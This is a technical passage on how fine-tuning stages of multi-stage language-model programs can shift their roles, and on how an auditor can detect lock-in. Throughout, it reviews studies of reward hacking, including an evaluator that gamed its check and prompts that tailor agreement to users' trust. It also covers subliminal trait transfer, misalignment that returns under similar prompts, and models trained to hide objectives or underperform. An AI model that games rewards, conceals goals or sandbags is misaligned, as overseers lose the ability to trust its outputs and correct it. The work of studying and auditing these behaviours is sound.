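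Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*. They trained 36 combinations of workflow, task, model size and weight sharing, once each. Separate adapters learned faster than shared weights and usually reached a higher peak, partly because the loss was averaged over the tokens of each output. A 50-token verdict then counts as much as a 5,000-token solution, so each of its tokens has 100 times the weight. Roles with short outputs therefore had too much influence on the shared training, and roles that wrote solutions learned slowly.

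When Zeng and colleagues rebalanced the loss, the shared adapter matched the speed and peak of the separate ones. Dividing the training badly between roles was therefore a bigger problem than sharing weights. Ziems and colleagues' main method averages in the same way as the loss before rebalancing, so a program with one very short stage could have the same imbalance.

When each role had a separate adapter and several copies of a role ran in parallel, that role's outputs could become more random and less accurate after its adapter's best checkpoint. Combining the copies' updates into one delayed the decline.

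All these comparisons measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the stages kept to their roles. Another result from Zeng and colleagues is the clearest evidence that separate weights do not guarantee this. In one workflow, a generator solved a problem and an evaluator returned a verdict and a critique. The answer went back for revision unless the verdict was "correct". Both roles received only the reward for the final answer.

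With separate adapters and the 1.7B model, accuracy on mathematics rose from 28.7% to 57.6%. But the evaluator had mostly learned to send back solutions that had hit the 5,120-token limit. The workflow rarely corrected a wrong answer that the generator had finished writing.

Zeng and colleagues then replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule that retried every cut-off solution. The change in accuracy was within noise for the 1.7B and 4B models, but not for the 0.6B model. For the two larger models, a length check could therefore replace a stage that was meant to judge mathematics. The program had improved a great deal, but anyone who took the evaluator's "correct" verdict as a judgment of the mathematics would have been misled.

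### What happens when trained models swap roles

A swap test places each trained model in the other's role. Zhao and colleagues tried this on the task of finding a path across a 10-by-10 grid. One agent used tools, and the other checked the results and chose the moves. With Qwen3-1.7B, the trained pair succeeded in 96% of cases before the swap and 6% after it, about the same as a single untrained model (5%).

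Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-OPD*, found losses from swapping in every trained system they tested, with one model writing code and the other writing tests. They trained these models by distillation, in which a larger teacher scores each token a student writes. One part of the training signal compares the teacher's prediction under the student's role $r_i$ with its prediction under the other role $r_j$:

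$$A_k^{\text{role}}=\log \pi_T(y_k\mid u,r_i,y_{<k})-\log \pi_T(y_k\mid u,r_j,y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $u$ is the input without a role description, and $y_k$ is the token. A positive value means the token fits the student's own role better. Raising the weight of this term from zero to the recommended value added 3.8 points to the loss from swapping, while the coder's accuracy on its own hardly changed.

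These losses are good evidence that the trained models had become different, but weaker evidence that each did its intended job, because a query writer that had learned to answer questions would also do badly when moved to another stage. Some of the loss may also come from giving a model an unfamiliar prompt. Zhong and colleagues reject that explanation because an untrained pair lost nothing when swapped. But the two models in that pair appear to be identical, in which case swapping them would change nothing.

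Distinct roles don't always require distinct weights. In Zhao and colleagues' main results, the grid-path system scored 96% with shared weights and 97% with separate ones, so the prompts and inputs were apparently enough to make one model do both jobs. A swap test isn't possible when the stages share a single adapter, so programs trained this way need other tests.

### Language drift

Joint training can also change the language that stages use with each other. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela studied this with one agent that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. When they trained the agents only on the quality of the German, the German improved but the intermediate English got worse. It still worked as a code between the agents but was no longer reliable English.

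The stages of the three-stage HotPotQA program have little opportunity to develop such a code, because no stage receives text that another stage wrote, and every query has to work with a fixed retriever. PAPILLON's first stage likewise has to write requests that an untuned external model can follow.

The HoVer program has a more direct channel because one trained stage writes notes for another. If some shorthand led to better queries, training would reward it even if people couldn't understand it. The notes that Ziems and colleagues show are still in plain English, but a few examples can't rule out that other notes have drifted from it.

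Agents can cooperate closely and still communicate in a way that a person can follow. When Zhao and colleagues trained their two grid-path agents separately and then combined them, the pair succeeded in 16% of cases, compared with 96% after joint training. They read the exchanges and found that one agent had learned to write suitable search algorithms, while the other had learned to check the results and correct the final moves.

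### Tests for individual stages

A stage-level test needs a written role, an input, and a way to judge the output without using the program's final score. For the HotPotQA program, a developer could start with these:

| Stage | Test | Sign of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First query | Look for names and facts that the question does not contain | The reference answer appears in more queries than before tuning |
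| 2. Second query | Compare the query with the question and the first passages | More unsupported names, or more searches that find nothing new |
| 3. Answer | Remove every passage that supports the answer | The stage still gives the correct answer |

The first test should exclude yes-or-no questions and questions that already contain the answer, such as those asking which of two people was born earlier. A base model may already include remembered answers in some queries, so the comparison with the untuned stage matters more than the raw count. Questions about invented people would give a cleaner test because the model can't remember their answers. Matching invented pages would need to be added to the collection.

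The last test is easier if the answer stage can decline to answer. Park and colleagues trained their generator to abstain when the passages seemed insufficient. When they forced it to answer those questions anyway, its accuracy was much lower, so it had been abstaining on questions it was more likely to get wrong. The HotPotQA program doesn't have this option, so stage 3 may have to guess.

A badly designed test can have the same flaw as the metric. Park and colleagues used an automatic check to decide whether a search had found enough evidence. A search passed if a retrieved document contained the reference answer, or if the generator's answer matched it. Under the second condition, a useless search would pass if the generator answered correctly from memory. They acknowledge that text matching can also pass a search when the answer appears in a document by coincidence. A stricter test would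 check whether the search retrieved the pages needed to answer the question, which HotPotQA identifies.

A test should also count different types of error separately. Zhong and colleagues examined cases where their coder and tester disagreed, and recorded whether each role revised a correct output or kept a wrong one. Distillation reduced revisions of correct outputs by more than half. But without information about which role had caused earlier disagreements, it also produced the highest rate of keeping wrong outputs among the systems they compared, even though that system's score on the CodeContests benchmark rose from 6.6% before training to 10.6%.

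### Replacing a tuned stage with an untuned one

Even when stages share an adapter, a developer can switch it on for some calls and off for others. For example, the HotPotQA program can run with tuned query stages and an untuned answer stage, or the reverse. If the prompts also change between versions, the test mixes their effects with those of the weights.

The following scores are invented:

| | Untuned answer stage | Tuned answer stage |
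|---|---|---|
| **Untuned query stages** | 34% | 37% |
| **Tuned query stages** | 36% | 47% |

Tuning the query stages alone adds 2 points and tuning the answer stage alone adds 3, but tuning both adds 13. The other 8 points come from tuning them together. This may not be a problem, since a better answer stage can do more with better passages. It may also mean that the tuned stages rely on a convention that an untuned model doesn't share. The 8-point gap helps locate which traces to read, but it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

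If a tuned query stage raises the score with any answer stage and retrieves more of the needed pages, it has probably become better at its job. If replacing it with the untuned version hardly changes the score, tuning may have done little for that stage, or the later stages may no longer depend on it. To find out which, the developer can feed the program queries written for unrelated questions. If the score still hardly changes, the program is answering without using its search results.

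Small interactions are hard to measure. With 1,500 questions and scores near 40%, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Combining four independent scores to estimate an interaction raises the standard error to about 2.5 points. Using the same questions for every version usually reduces this error.

With more stages, pairs of comparisons become confusing. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ADOPT*, use Shapley values to estimate how much each stage's new prompt contributes to the score. The method averages the effect of changing one stage over all combinations of old and new prompts in the others:

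$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq M\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

$M$ is the set of all $m$ stages, $S$ is a set of stages that have the new version, and $v$ is the program's score. *ADOPT* estimates Shapley values from combinations it has already tested and uses them to decide which prompts to improve further. The same formula could compare tuned and untuned weights, and a three-stage program has only eight combinations to test. However, a stage that has taken over another's job can still have a high Shapley value, because the value is calculated from the program's score.

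*ADOPT* also has a language model infer each stage's intended role from the program's code and prompts, which could help a developer who never wrote the roles down. It then uses successful runs to refine its description of how each stage affects the result. A developer checking roles should skip this second step, because the stages may already have drifted from their intended roles in those runs. The developer should also use the code and prompts from before tuning.

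### Comparing the text before and after

The most direct check is to give the tuned and untuned versions of a stage the same inputs and compare their outputs. The inputs should come from saved traces, because if each version runs in its own program, stage 2 may write a different query only because stage 1 found different passages. Park and colleagues used the same principle to compare answer stages. They gave their generator the passages that two competing systems had found, and it answered more accurately than those systems had.

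Software can pick out the outputs that changed most, for example in length, sentence form or the number of names absent from the input. A person then has to decide whether each change is an improvement, acceptable or a shift in the stage's role. It helps to hide the final score and which version produced each output, since reviewers may excuse a strange query if they know the answer was correct.

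Zhong and colleagues' comparison of two role descriptions could also help with this sorting. A frozen model could score each of stage 1's queries twice, once under the description of a query writer and once under the description of an answerer. If the first score fell relative to the second after tuning, the outputs would be marked for review. Zhong and colleagues used the comparison for training, and nobody has shown that it works as an audit.

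The sample has to be large enough to contain rare behaviour. If a shift appears in 5% of runs, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. Reading only successful runs or only failures would give a biased picture, so the developer should sample from all runs and record each run's final result separately. The developer can then measure whether the off-role behaviour raises the success rate and so is likely to spread in the next round.

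## Whether a shift stays in the weights when the prompt changes

Suppose a comparison of outputs shows that stage 1 of the HotPotQA program has undergone a real role shift and, since tuning, often puts a remembered answer into its search query. Deleting the worked examples that show this habit won't end it if the weight step has also trained it into the adapter. The result is then lock-in, which means that a role shift persists after the prompt that first produced it is gone.

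### Four combinations of weights and prompt

A developer can test for lock-in by varying a stage's weights and prompt separately. This involves running the stage with the original and the tuned weights, each under the plain and the optimized prompt, and measuring how often it leaves its role in each of the four combinations.

The rates here are invented. With the original weights, stage 1 puts a remembered answer into 10% of its queries under the plain prompt and 30% under the optimized one, so the prompt causes a shift of 20 points before any training. The tuned weights could then show any of these patterns:

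| Pattern | Tuned weights, plain prompt | Tuned weights, optimized prompt | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 10% | 30% | Training has not affected the behaviour, and deleting the examples removes it |
| Lock-in | 28% | 34% | The behaviour continues without the examples |
| Tied to the prompt | 11% | 55% | Training has strengthened the behaviour, but only where the optimized prompt is present |
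| Correction | 4% | 9% | Training has made the behaviour rarer |

One number summarizes how much of the prompt's effect has moved into the weights:

$$C=\frac{r_{\text{tuned, plain}}-r_{\text{original, plain}}}{r_{\text{original, optimized}}-r_{\text{original, plain}}}$$

Here $r$ is the off-role rate for a given combination of weights and prompt. $C$ is 0 for the prompt-only pattern, 0.9 for lock-in, 0.05 when the behaviour is tied to the prompt, and −0.3 for correction.

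A developer who compared only the finished program with the original would see a rise from 10% to 30% in the prompt-only case and from 10% to 34% in the lock-in case. These look almost the same but need different repairs. Testing the tuned weights only under the plain prompt would miss a behaviour that is tied to the optimized prompt.

The formula is undefined if the rate is 10% under both prompts with the original weights. If the rate is then 28% under both prompts with the tuned weights, the shift came from training and not from either prompt, probably because the outcome filter favoured runs that contained the behaviour. This is not lock-in in the strict sense, but editing the prompt is just as unlikely to remove the shift.

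All four combinations need to run on the same saved inputs. With 500 inputs, the difference between 10% and 28% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the test can easily detect lock-in of this size. P→W→P also ends with a third prompt, which needs its own column because users will get that prompt.

Whether the shift stays in the weights probably depends on which prompt the training pairs contain. Prompt replacement trains the stage to write off-role queries under the plain prompt, so lock-in is the natural result. If the worked examples stay in the training pairs, as they apparently do by default in DSPy, the model can learn to associate the behaviour with those examples.

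None of the studies of multi-stage programs described so far has run this test on roles. Soylu and colleagues report final scores and warn that the two kinds of tuning could interact in unexpected ways. Ziems and colleagues kept the same prompts through training and testing. Tiwari and colleagues crossed weights with prompts, but they used tasks with a single model call and measured accuracy. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but for now the best evidence comes from experiments on single models.

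### Good outputs, trained under a different prompt

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) ran the experiment closest to prompt replacement in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each had one wrong test case. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which they counted as a hack. When the system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, it hacked 28% of the time.

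They then built a training set with no hacks. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, kept honest ones, and used a language model to judge the ones they kept. Azarbal also read many of the samples and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the original system prompt and another without it.

The copy trained with the prompt in place hacked less than before, but the copy trained without it hacked significantly more, even though it had learned only from honest solutions and was tested on the same kind of problems it had trained on.

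The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each solution. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. With the system prompt gone, nothing in the training pair explained this focus on the tests, so the model learned to focus on them without being prompted. Training on the solutions alone would check this explanation. Readers of the post suggested this experiment, and Azarbal agreed that it would be informative, but the post does not include it.

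The effect also depends on how often a model already hacks. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

The filter in this experiment was much stricter than the one in a language-model program, because it checked for the unwanted behaviour itself. The outcome filter for the HotPotQA program checks only the final answer. Even deleting every trace with a remembered answer in the query might not prevent lock-in. Stage 1 could produce reasoning that the animal is probably the Key deer, followed by a neutral query. This trace would not be deleted, and the weight step would train the model on the reasoning as well as the query.

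There are good reasons not to expect an effect of the same size. The system prompt openly encouraged hacking, whereas a prompt optimizer usually adds examples or instructions that only happen to contain a shortcut. The experiment also tested only one kind of task, plus a multiple-choice version of it, and used a single model call rather than a multi-stage program.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

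Research on subliminal learning suggests that even removing the reasoning, or keeping only text that looks entirely innocent, may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated and extended their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The researchers tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves wolves, for example, and then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining outputs without the prompt about wolves. The researchers then ask the student to name its favourite animal.

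This is also a form of prompt replacement, and the teacher and student share a base model, as they do when a program trains on its own traces. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent when the base model is shared, but can also occur between different models if the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

After training, a Qwen2.5-7B student with a rank-32 LoRA adapter mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given Qwen's default system prompt, which it had also seen in training. The rate was 8.9% before training, and only 12.9% after training when the system prompt was empty. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, the effect vanished or became much weaker.

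Their other results also make the effect look fragile. It was strongest at a middle rank, which differed by animal, and full fine-tuning removed it. A preference for dolphins did not transfer, and no preference transferred with Llama 3.1.

Later work also finds that the strength of transfer varies, but it shows that a wider range of traits can transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite 9% of the time when it was the owl and 65% when it was the colour crimson. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students trained only on numbers attempted to hack in 58.3% of episodes, so behaviours can transfer as well as preferences. All its students remained below their teachers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a trait similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than it picks up the teacher's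 own trait. A role test that checks only for the exact behaviour in the old worked examples could therefore miss a related one.

Picking up hidden traits is a secondary risk for the three-stage program. The traces are about the task, so they can pass on off-role behaviour through their visible content, and a few hundred traces are far fewer than 10,000 examples. The adapter in the 2024 experiments also changed only the query and key matrices of the attention layers, whereas Nief and colleagues traced the effect mainly to early feed-forward layers. The research is therefore weak evidence that a program will pick up hidden traits, but it is a good reason to measure a stage's behaviour after training even when the training data look clean.

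The trait appeared most strongly under the prompt the student had trained with, so the measurement should use that prompt. With prompt replacement, that is the plain prompt.

### When the prompt stays in place during training

Inoculation prompting reverses the idea behind prompt replacement. The developer tells the model in the training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, trains it on data that contain that behaviour, and removes the instruction afterwards.

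Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a special system prompt during training, GPT-4.1 learned both habits. When every training example came with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. The instruction can also weaken the habit that training is meant to teach. GPT-4.1 used capitals less reliably when trained with it, but this did not happen in a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B.

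The table sets these experiments beside the two ways of training a program:

| Case | Prompt that produced the outputs | Prompt in the training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Azarbal and colleagues | Encourages hacks | No encouragement |
| Subliminal learning | Gives the model a favourite animal | Default |
| Program with prompt replacement | Optimized | Plain |
| Inoculation prompting | Varies | Asks for the unwanted behaviour |
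| Program with the prompt left in place | Optimized | Optimized |

If the optimized prompt encourages an off-role behaviour, leaving the prompt in the training pairs may accidentally inoculate the model against that behaviour. One result suggests that worked examples can do this too, not only instructions. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B on solutions that passed only the visible test. Adding a worked example of such a solution to the training prompts was among their most effective inoculations.

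They also found that prompts which draw out a behaviour more strongly before training tend to inoculate better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure this. But small differences in wording can matter a lot. In a test on flattery, a prompt to treat the user's solution as correct became much less effective when its first word was changed from "Behave" to "Respond". An optimizer selects prompts by score, so any inoculation they provide would be accidental.

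Leaving the prompt in place also has a drawback, because the gains may become tied to it. In Tiwari and colleagues' CodeIO tests, the trained weights lost most of their advantage without the evolved prompt.

### Behaviour that returns with a similar prompt

Inoculation often hides a behaviour without removing it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of harmful advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. To inoculate the model, they used a system prompt during training that described it as a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without that prompt and 48.1% of the time with it.

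Some of the 48.1% may be obedience, since the prompt asks for malice. Measuring how much requires running the original weights under the same prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) included that comparison, and its design is the closest published one to the two-by-two test. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 trained on secure code, and GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt (the inoculated model) under eight system prompts. Even harmless prompts, such as one asking for a truth-seeking AI, drew misaligned answers from the inoculated model but not from the other two.

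The training data in that test did not come from the model itself, whereas a program trains on its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether this matters by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. With the training prompt restored, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. Prompts with similar or opposite wording had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. That is encouraging for programs. Training on a model's own outputs also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but it did not help Qwen3-32B.

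The two-by-two test therefore needs more columns. A behaviour that is absent under the plain prompt may return when someone rewrites the optimized prompt, shortens it, or runs the optimizer again. The test also needs prompts that forbid the behaviour, because in another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought back a persona trained under the opposite instruction. Choosing prompts only by their resemblance to the old one is unreliable. Kwon and colleagues found that similarity in wording and meaning predicted some of the cases where misaligned answers returned, but failed to predict the return of a habit of writing in capitals. The model's internal activations predicted both well.

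Using an invented word as the cue does not solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked unsafe training material with an invented token so that no ordinary prompt would contain the cue. All three related prompts in its test still raised the rate of misaligned answers, although none contained the token.

The question, like the prompt, can cue the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. Stage 1 might likewise insert remembered answers only for famous people. Its off-role rate could then look low on test questions about obscure people, so the saved inputs should include the kinds of question on which the behaviour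 first appeared.

The settings in this research still differ greatly from the HotPotQA program. Most of the research deals with harmful answers, which developers have already trained the models to avoid. The models have no such training against guessing an answer before searching for it. Fine-tuning could therefore make this habit persist more easily, or the habit could be so common in the base model that fine-tuning hardly changes it. No one has measured either possibility in a multi-stage program.

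### Whether a developer can undo the shift

When a shortcut is part of why the score rose, a weight step that preserves the gain after the prompt changes will tend to preserve the shortcut too. With Mistral on HotPotQA, the adapter may have taken over the whole benefit of the worked examples, along with the habits they demonstrated. Weak training often carries over too little to make a shortcut persist, as the collapse and recovery on Iris suggest, but a developer has little reason to keep a weight step that transfers so little.

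The last P in P→W→P might correct the behaviour, depending on the metric. Suppose again that runs with a remembered answer succeed 60% of the time and other runs 30%. With the behaviour in 28% of runs, the program scores 38.4%. A new prompt that returned the behaviour to 10% of runs would lower the score to 33.0%, so the optimizer would reject it unless it also added more than 5.4 points in some other way. The optimizer could still select the prompt by chance, because a score on 250 comparison questions has a standard error of about 3 points.

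If the off-role runs succeed only 20% of the time, the same correction raises the score from 27.2% to 29.0%, so the optimizer is more likely to select it. A later prompt step therefore tends to correct shifts that lower the score and keep those that raise it. The developer could penalize off-role queries in the metric or describe them in GEPA's written feedback. Either change could produce a prompt that suppresses the behaviour, but the weights would stay the same, so the behaviour might return when the prompt next changes.

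Further training can change the weights. Tiwari and colleagues offer some evidence that models can still learn from it, at least when their prompts and weights were optimized together. After training on physics questions, a model optimized this way reached 24.2% on HoVer-hard within 400 further steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 19.9% for a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. But this result concerns learning a new task. Removing an old habit is a different problem, and it requires training data that distinguish on-role outputs from off-role ones.

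Even fine-tuning on suitable data may not remove a shift completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test. Under a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of code, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. At that rate, a developer would need about 730 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to respond as it does without that prompt. The equivalent for a query stage would be to train under the old optimized prompt on queries that keep to the stage's role.

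Removing an unmerged adapter is the surest way to undo the shift in the weights, but it also removes the adapter's gains. In the 2024 experiments on HotPotQA, going back from P→W→P to P would lower the score by at most 3.8 points, so lock-in could be undone with little loss in programs like these. The loss would be much larger on CodeIO, where Tiwari and colleagues' combined training scored 13.5 points higher than prompt optimization alone.

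Those figures assume that the developer also restores the prompts from the first P. The prompts from the last P may contain worked examples that the tuned model wrote. If those examples include remembered answers, the original model may imitate them, and the shift would then persist without the adapter. Running the original weights with the final prompts would show whether this happens.

A developer who has kept every earlier program can go back further, but the version after the first P may already contain the shift. If its prompt introduced the shift, only the untuned program predates it, and for Mistral that program answered 17.2% of the questions correctly. In that case it makes more sense to keep the untuned program as a reference, correct the metric, and run the first P again. Developers also can't detect a shift just by saving versions. DSPy returns the candidate with the highest validation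 score, which may be the one that takes the shortcut most often.

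## Auditing a program before and after its stages are fine-tuned

An auditor checks whether each stage of a program keeps to its role and, if one does not, tries to find out why. The auditor may be the developer or someone who had no part in the tuning. Fine-tuning removes some of the evidence an auditor can use, but it leaves most of it and adds some that a prompt-optimized program lacks.

### What there is to examine

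The table compares the three-stage HotPotQA program after the first P step with the same program after a weight step that uses prompt replacement. It uses the earlier example of 338 successful traces with Mistral-7B.

| Evidence | After P | After P→W |
|---|---|---|
| Code, signatures and plain instructions | Readable | Unchanged |
| Worked examples | Up to three per stage | None, until another P adds new ones |
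| Queries, passages, reasoning and answers | Readable in every run | Still readable |
| Training data | None | 1,014 pairs of prompt and output |
| Weights | The base model | The base model and an adapter of about 14 million numbers |
| Behaviour | Testable on any input | Testable with the adapter on or off |

The intermediate texts are the auditor's best evidence both before and after fine-tuning. If stage 1 searches for "Key deer Florida Keys" when the question names no deer, the auditor can see that query in the saved trace, whether the prompt or the adapter caused it.

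Fine-tuning removes an easy way to find what causes the remembered answers. Before fine-tuning, the auditor can test all eight subsets of the three worked examples in stage 1's prompt, including the empty set. Running each subset on 500 saved inputs takes 4,000 model calls, fewer than the 4,500 that the prompt search used. If the remembered answers disappear whenever a certain example is missing, that example is the cause. After fine-tuning, the nearest equivalent is to leave one trace out of the training set and train again, which would take 338 training runs to cover every trace. Removing all the suspicious traces at once would take a single run, but it would test only the auditor's guess about which traces matter.

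The training pairs make up for part of this loss. An auditor can search them for stage 1 queries that contain the reference answer to see whether the training set demonstrated the shortcut. However, if a worked example led stage 1 to put an answer in its query, prompt replacement makes the query look unprompted in the training file. The auditor then needs the original trace, saved with its full prompt, to see where the habit came from. The pairs also record what the model trained on, which can differ from what it learned. For example, Azarbal and colleagues' model hacked more after training only on honest solutions.

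After P→W→P, the program's prompts contain worked examples again, so they look as informative as they did before fine-tuning. But a habit that appears in those examples may come from the adapter, and an auditor needs the two-by-two test of weights and prompts to find out whether it does.

### Reading instructions and reading examples

Losing the old prompts matters only to the extent that an auditor could have learned from them. If a prompt told the model to name the likely answer in its query, an auditor could easily find and delete that instruction. A worked example is harder to audit because it shows one question, some reasoning and one query without stating a rule. The auditor has to guess whether the model will imitate the query's length, its form or the remembered answer inside it.

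Experiments suggest that such guesses are unreliable. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) tested how well models extract labelled fields from scanned forms. It kept the number of worked examples at three, the maximum in the 2024 experiments, and varied only which examples the prompt contained. The choice of examples measurably changed the results of both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, and more complex examples were not consistently better.

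Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, tried random sets of examples on five text-classification tasks. They note that sensible-looking examples can cause failures, and that the same example can have different effects on different inputs. They could partly predict which sets would work, but only with predictors trained on the results of many recorded runs. For the inputs on which few sets worked, the predictor also used the target model's internal activations. An auditor who only reads the examples has neither the run results nor the activations.

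A prompt can work even when it makes no sense. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) removed words from worked examples until the examples read as gibberish, and the results matched or beat those of leading prompt optimizers on several tasks. Removing words from an instruction also worked. On a set of arithmetic problems, InstructGPT scored 81.5% with a well-known sentence asking for step-by-step work and 86.7% with the shortened version, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". Neither intuition nor existing methods for estimating each word's importance could reliably identify the words to remove.

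Training can further weaken the connection between a prompt's meaning and its effect. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) trained models with more than 30 hand-written templates for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models often learned as quickly from misleading or irrelevant templates as from instructive ones. Those models are old, but fine-tuning with the optimized prompt left in the training pairs works in a similar way, so the model can learn a behaviour from the outputs even if the prompt describes something else.

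*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) found a more extreme mismatch in prompts made of trained numbers instead of words. Such a prompt could solve one task while the words closest to it described another. This problem doesn't affect DSPy's prompt optimizers, which produce ordinary text.

The effect of a readable prompt also depends on the model. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) used GEPA to write instructions for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's score on formal algebra proofs rose from 91.7% with the starting prompt to 100% with the final one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.0% with both prompts, slightly below the 52.8% it reached with a hand-written prompt. The percentages are consistent with a test of 36 problems, so small differences mean little. Fine-tuning changes the model for which the first P chose a prompt, so an auditor who tested that prompt before W can't assume that it will have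 the same effect afterwards.

The optimizer's history is not a reliable explanation either. *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues) describes GEPA's sequence of revisions as hard to interpret. In one of the paper's tests, GEPA started from a defective prompt and lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 23.81% to 13.50%. The paper's alternative method labels each hypothesis about a failure before rewriting the prompt, which gives an auditor more of a record to follow.

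### Whether optimized prompts state their shortcuts

Instructions written by a language model have a better record than worked examples. Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

- **Multiple-choice questions:** half of the questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint.
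- **Advice to users with false beliefs:** the reward favoured agreeing with users whose history showed that they trusted the model uncritically.
- **Word chains:** the model had to criticize its own chains of linked words, but mentioning a flaw could make the grader reject the chain.

In all three tasks, most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack plainly. One prompt for the advice task told the model to look through the user's history for signs of blind trust, confirm a trusting user's suspicion, and debunk the same kind of suspicion in a more sceptical user. Models that hacked at similar rates after reinforcement learning mentioned the hack less consistently in their reasoning. This comparison favours the prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can hack without reasoning about it.

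A language model then deleted the instructions that described hacking. Hacking generally fell, and performance on the real task improved. But some edited prompts still contained remnants that indirectly encouraged hacking, so an auditor should test a corrected prompt as well as read it.

Another limitation, which matters more for the HotPotQA program, is that the optimized prompt may never mention a hack that the model already uses without instructions. For example, stage 1's base model may already put remembered answers into some of its queries, and GEPA could raise the score in other ways while leaving that behavior in place.

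A shortcut stated in a prompt can also look harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a language-model judge checked another model's written reasons for reporting defects. A prompt revision raised the share of reasons that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the precision of the defect reports did not change. An auditor reading this revision might mistake it for advice on style.

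Changing the situation can reveal a shortcut that a reader has missed. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) designed a game in which each agent must avoid a hidden unsafe option. Only another agent can identify that option, by paying for a query and then posting a warning. GEPA raised the team success of agents built on the model Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, while their query use fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value, so the agents could avoid it without a query. When Malenfant kept the optimized prompts but changed which option was unsafe, success fell to 12.5% under one new rule and to 0% under another.

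Those agents had stopped gathering information, and a query stage might do the same if it relied on remembered answers. An auditor of the HotPotQA program could change a fact in the stored pages and check whether the answer changes too. This test works equally well before and after fine-tuning.

### Searching for trained-in behaviour

After fine-tuning, the auditor may have to find a behaviour that no prompt describes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four human teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its reward, and which had been trained further to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams detected the objective. In a later exercise by other researchers, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

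Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues made an AI agent the auditor. They used LoRA adapters to build 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattery, invented citations and a hidden bias towards Russia's interests. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to admit to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it could name ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if at least one was correct.

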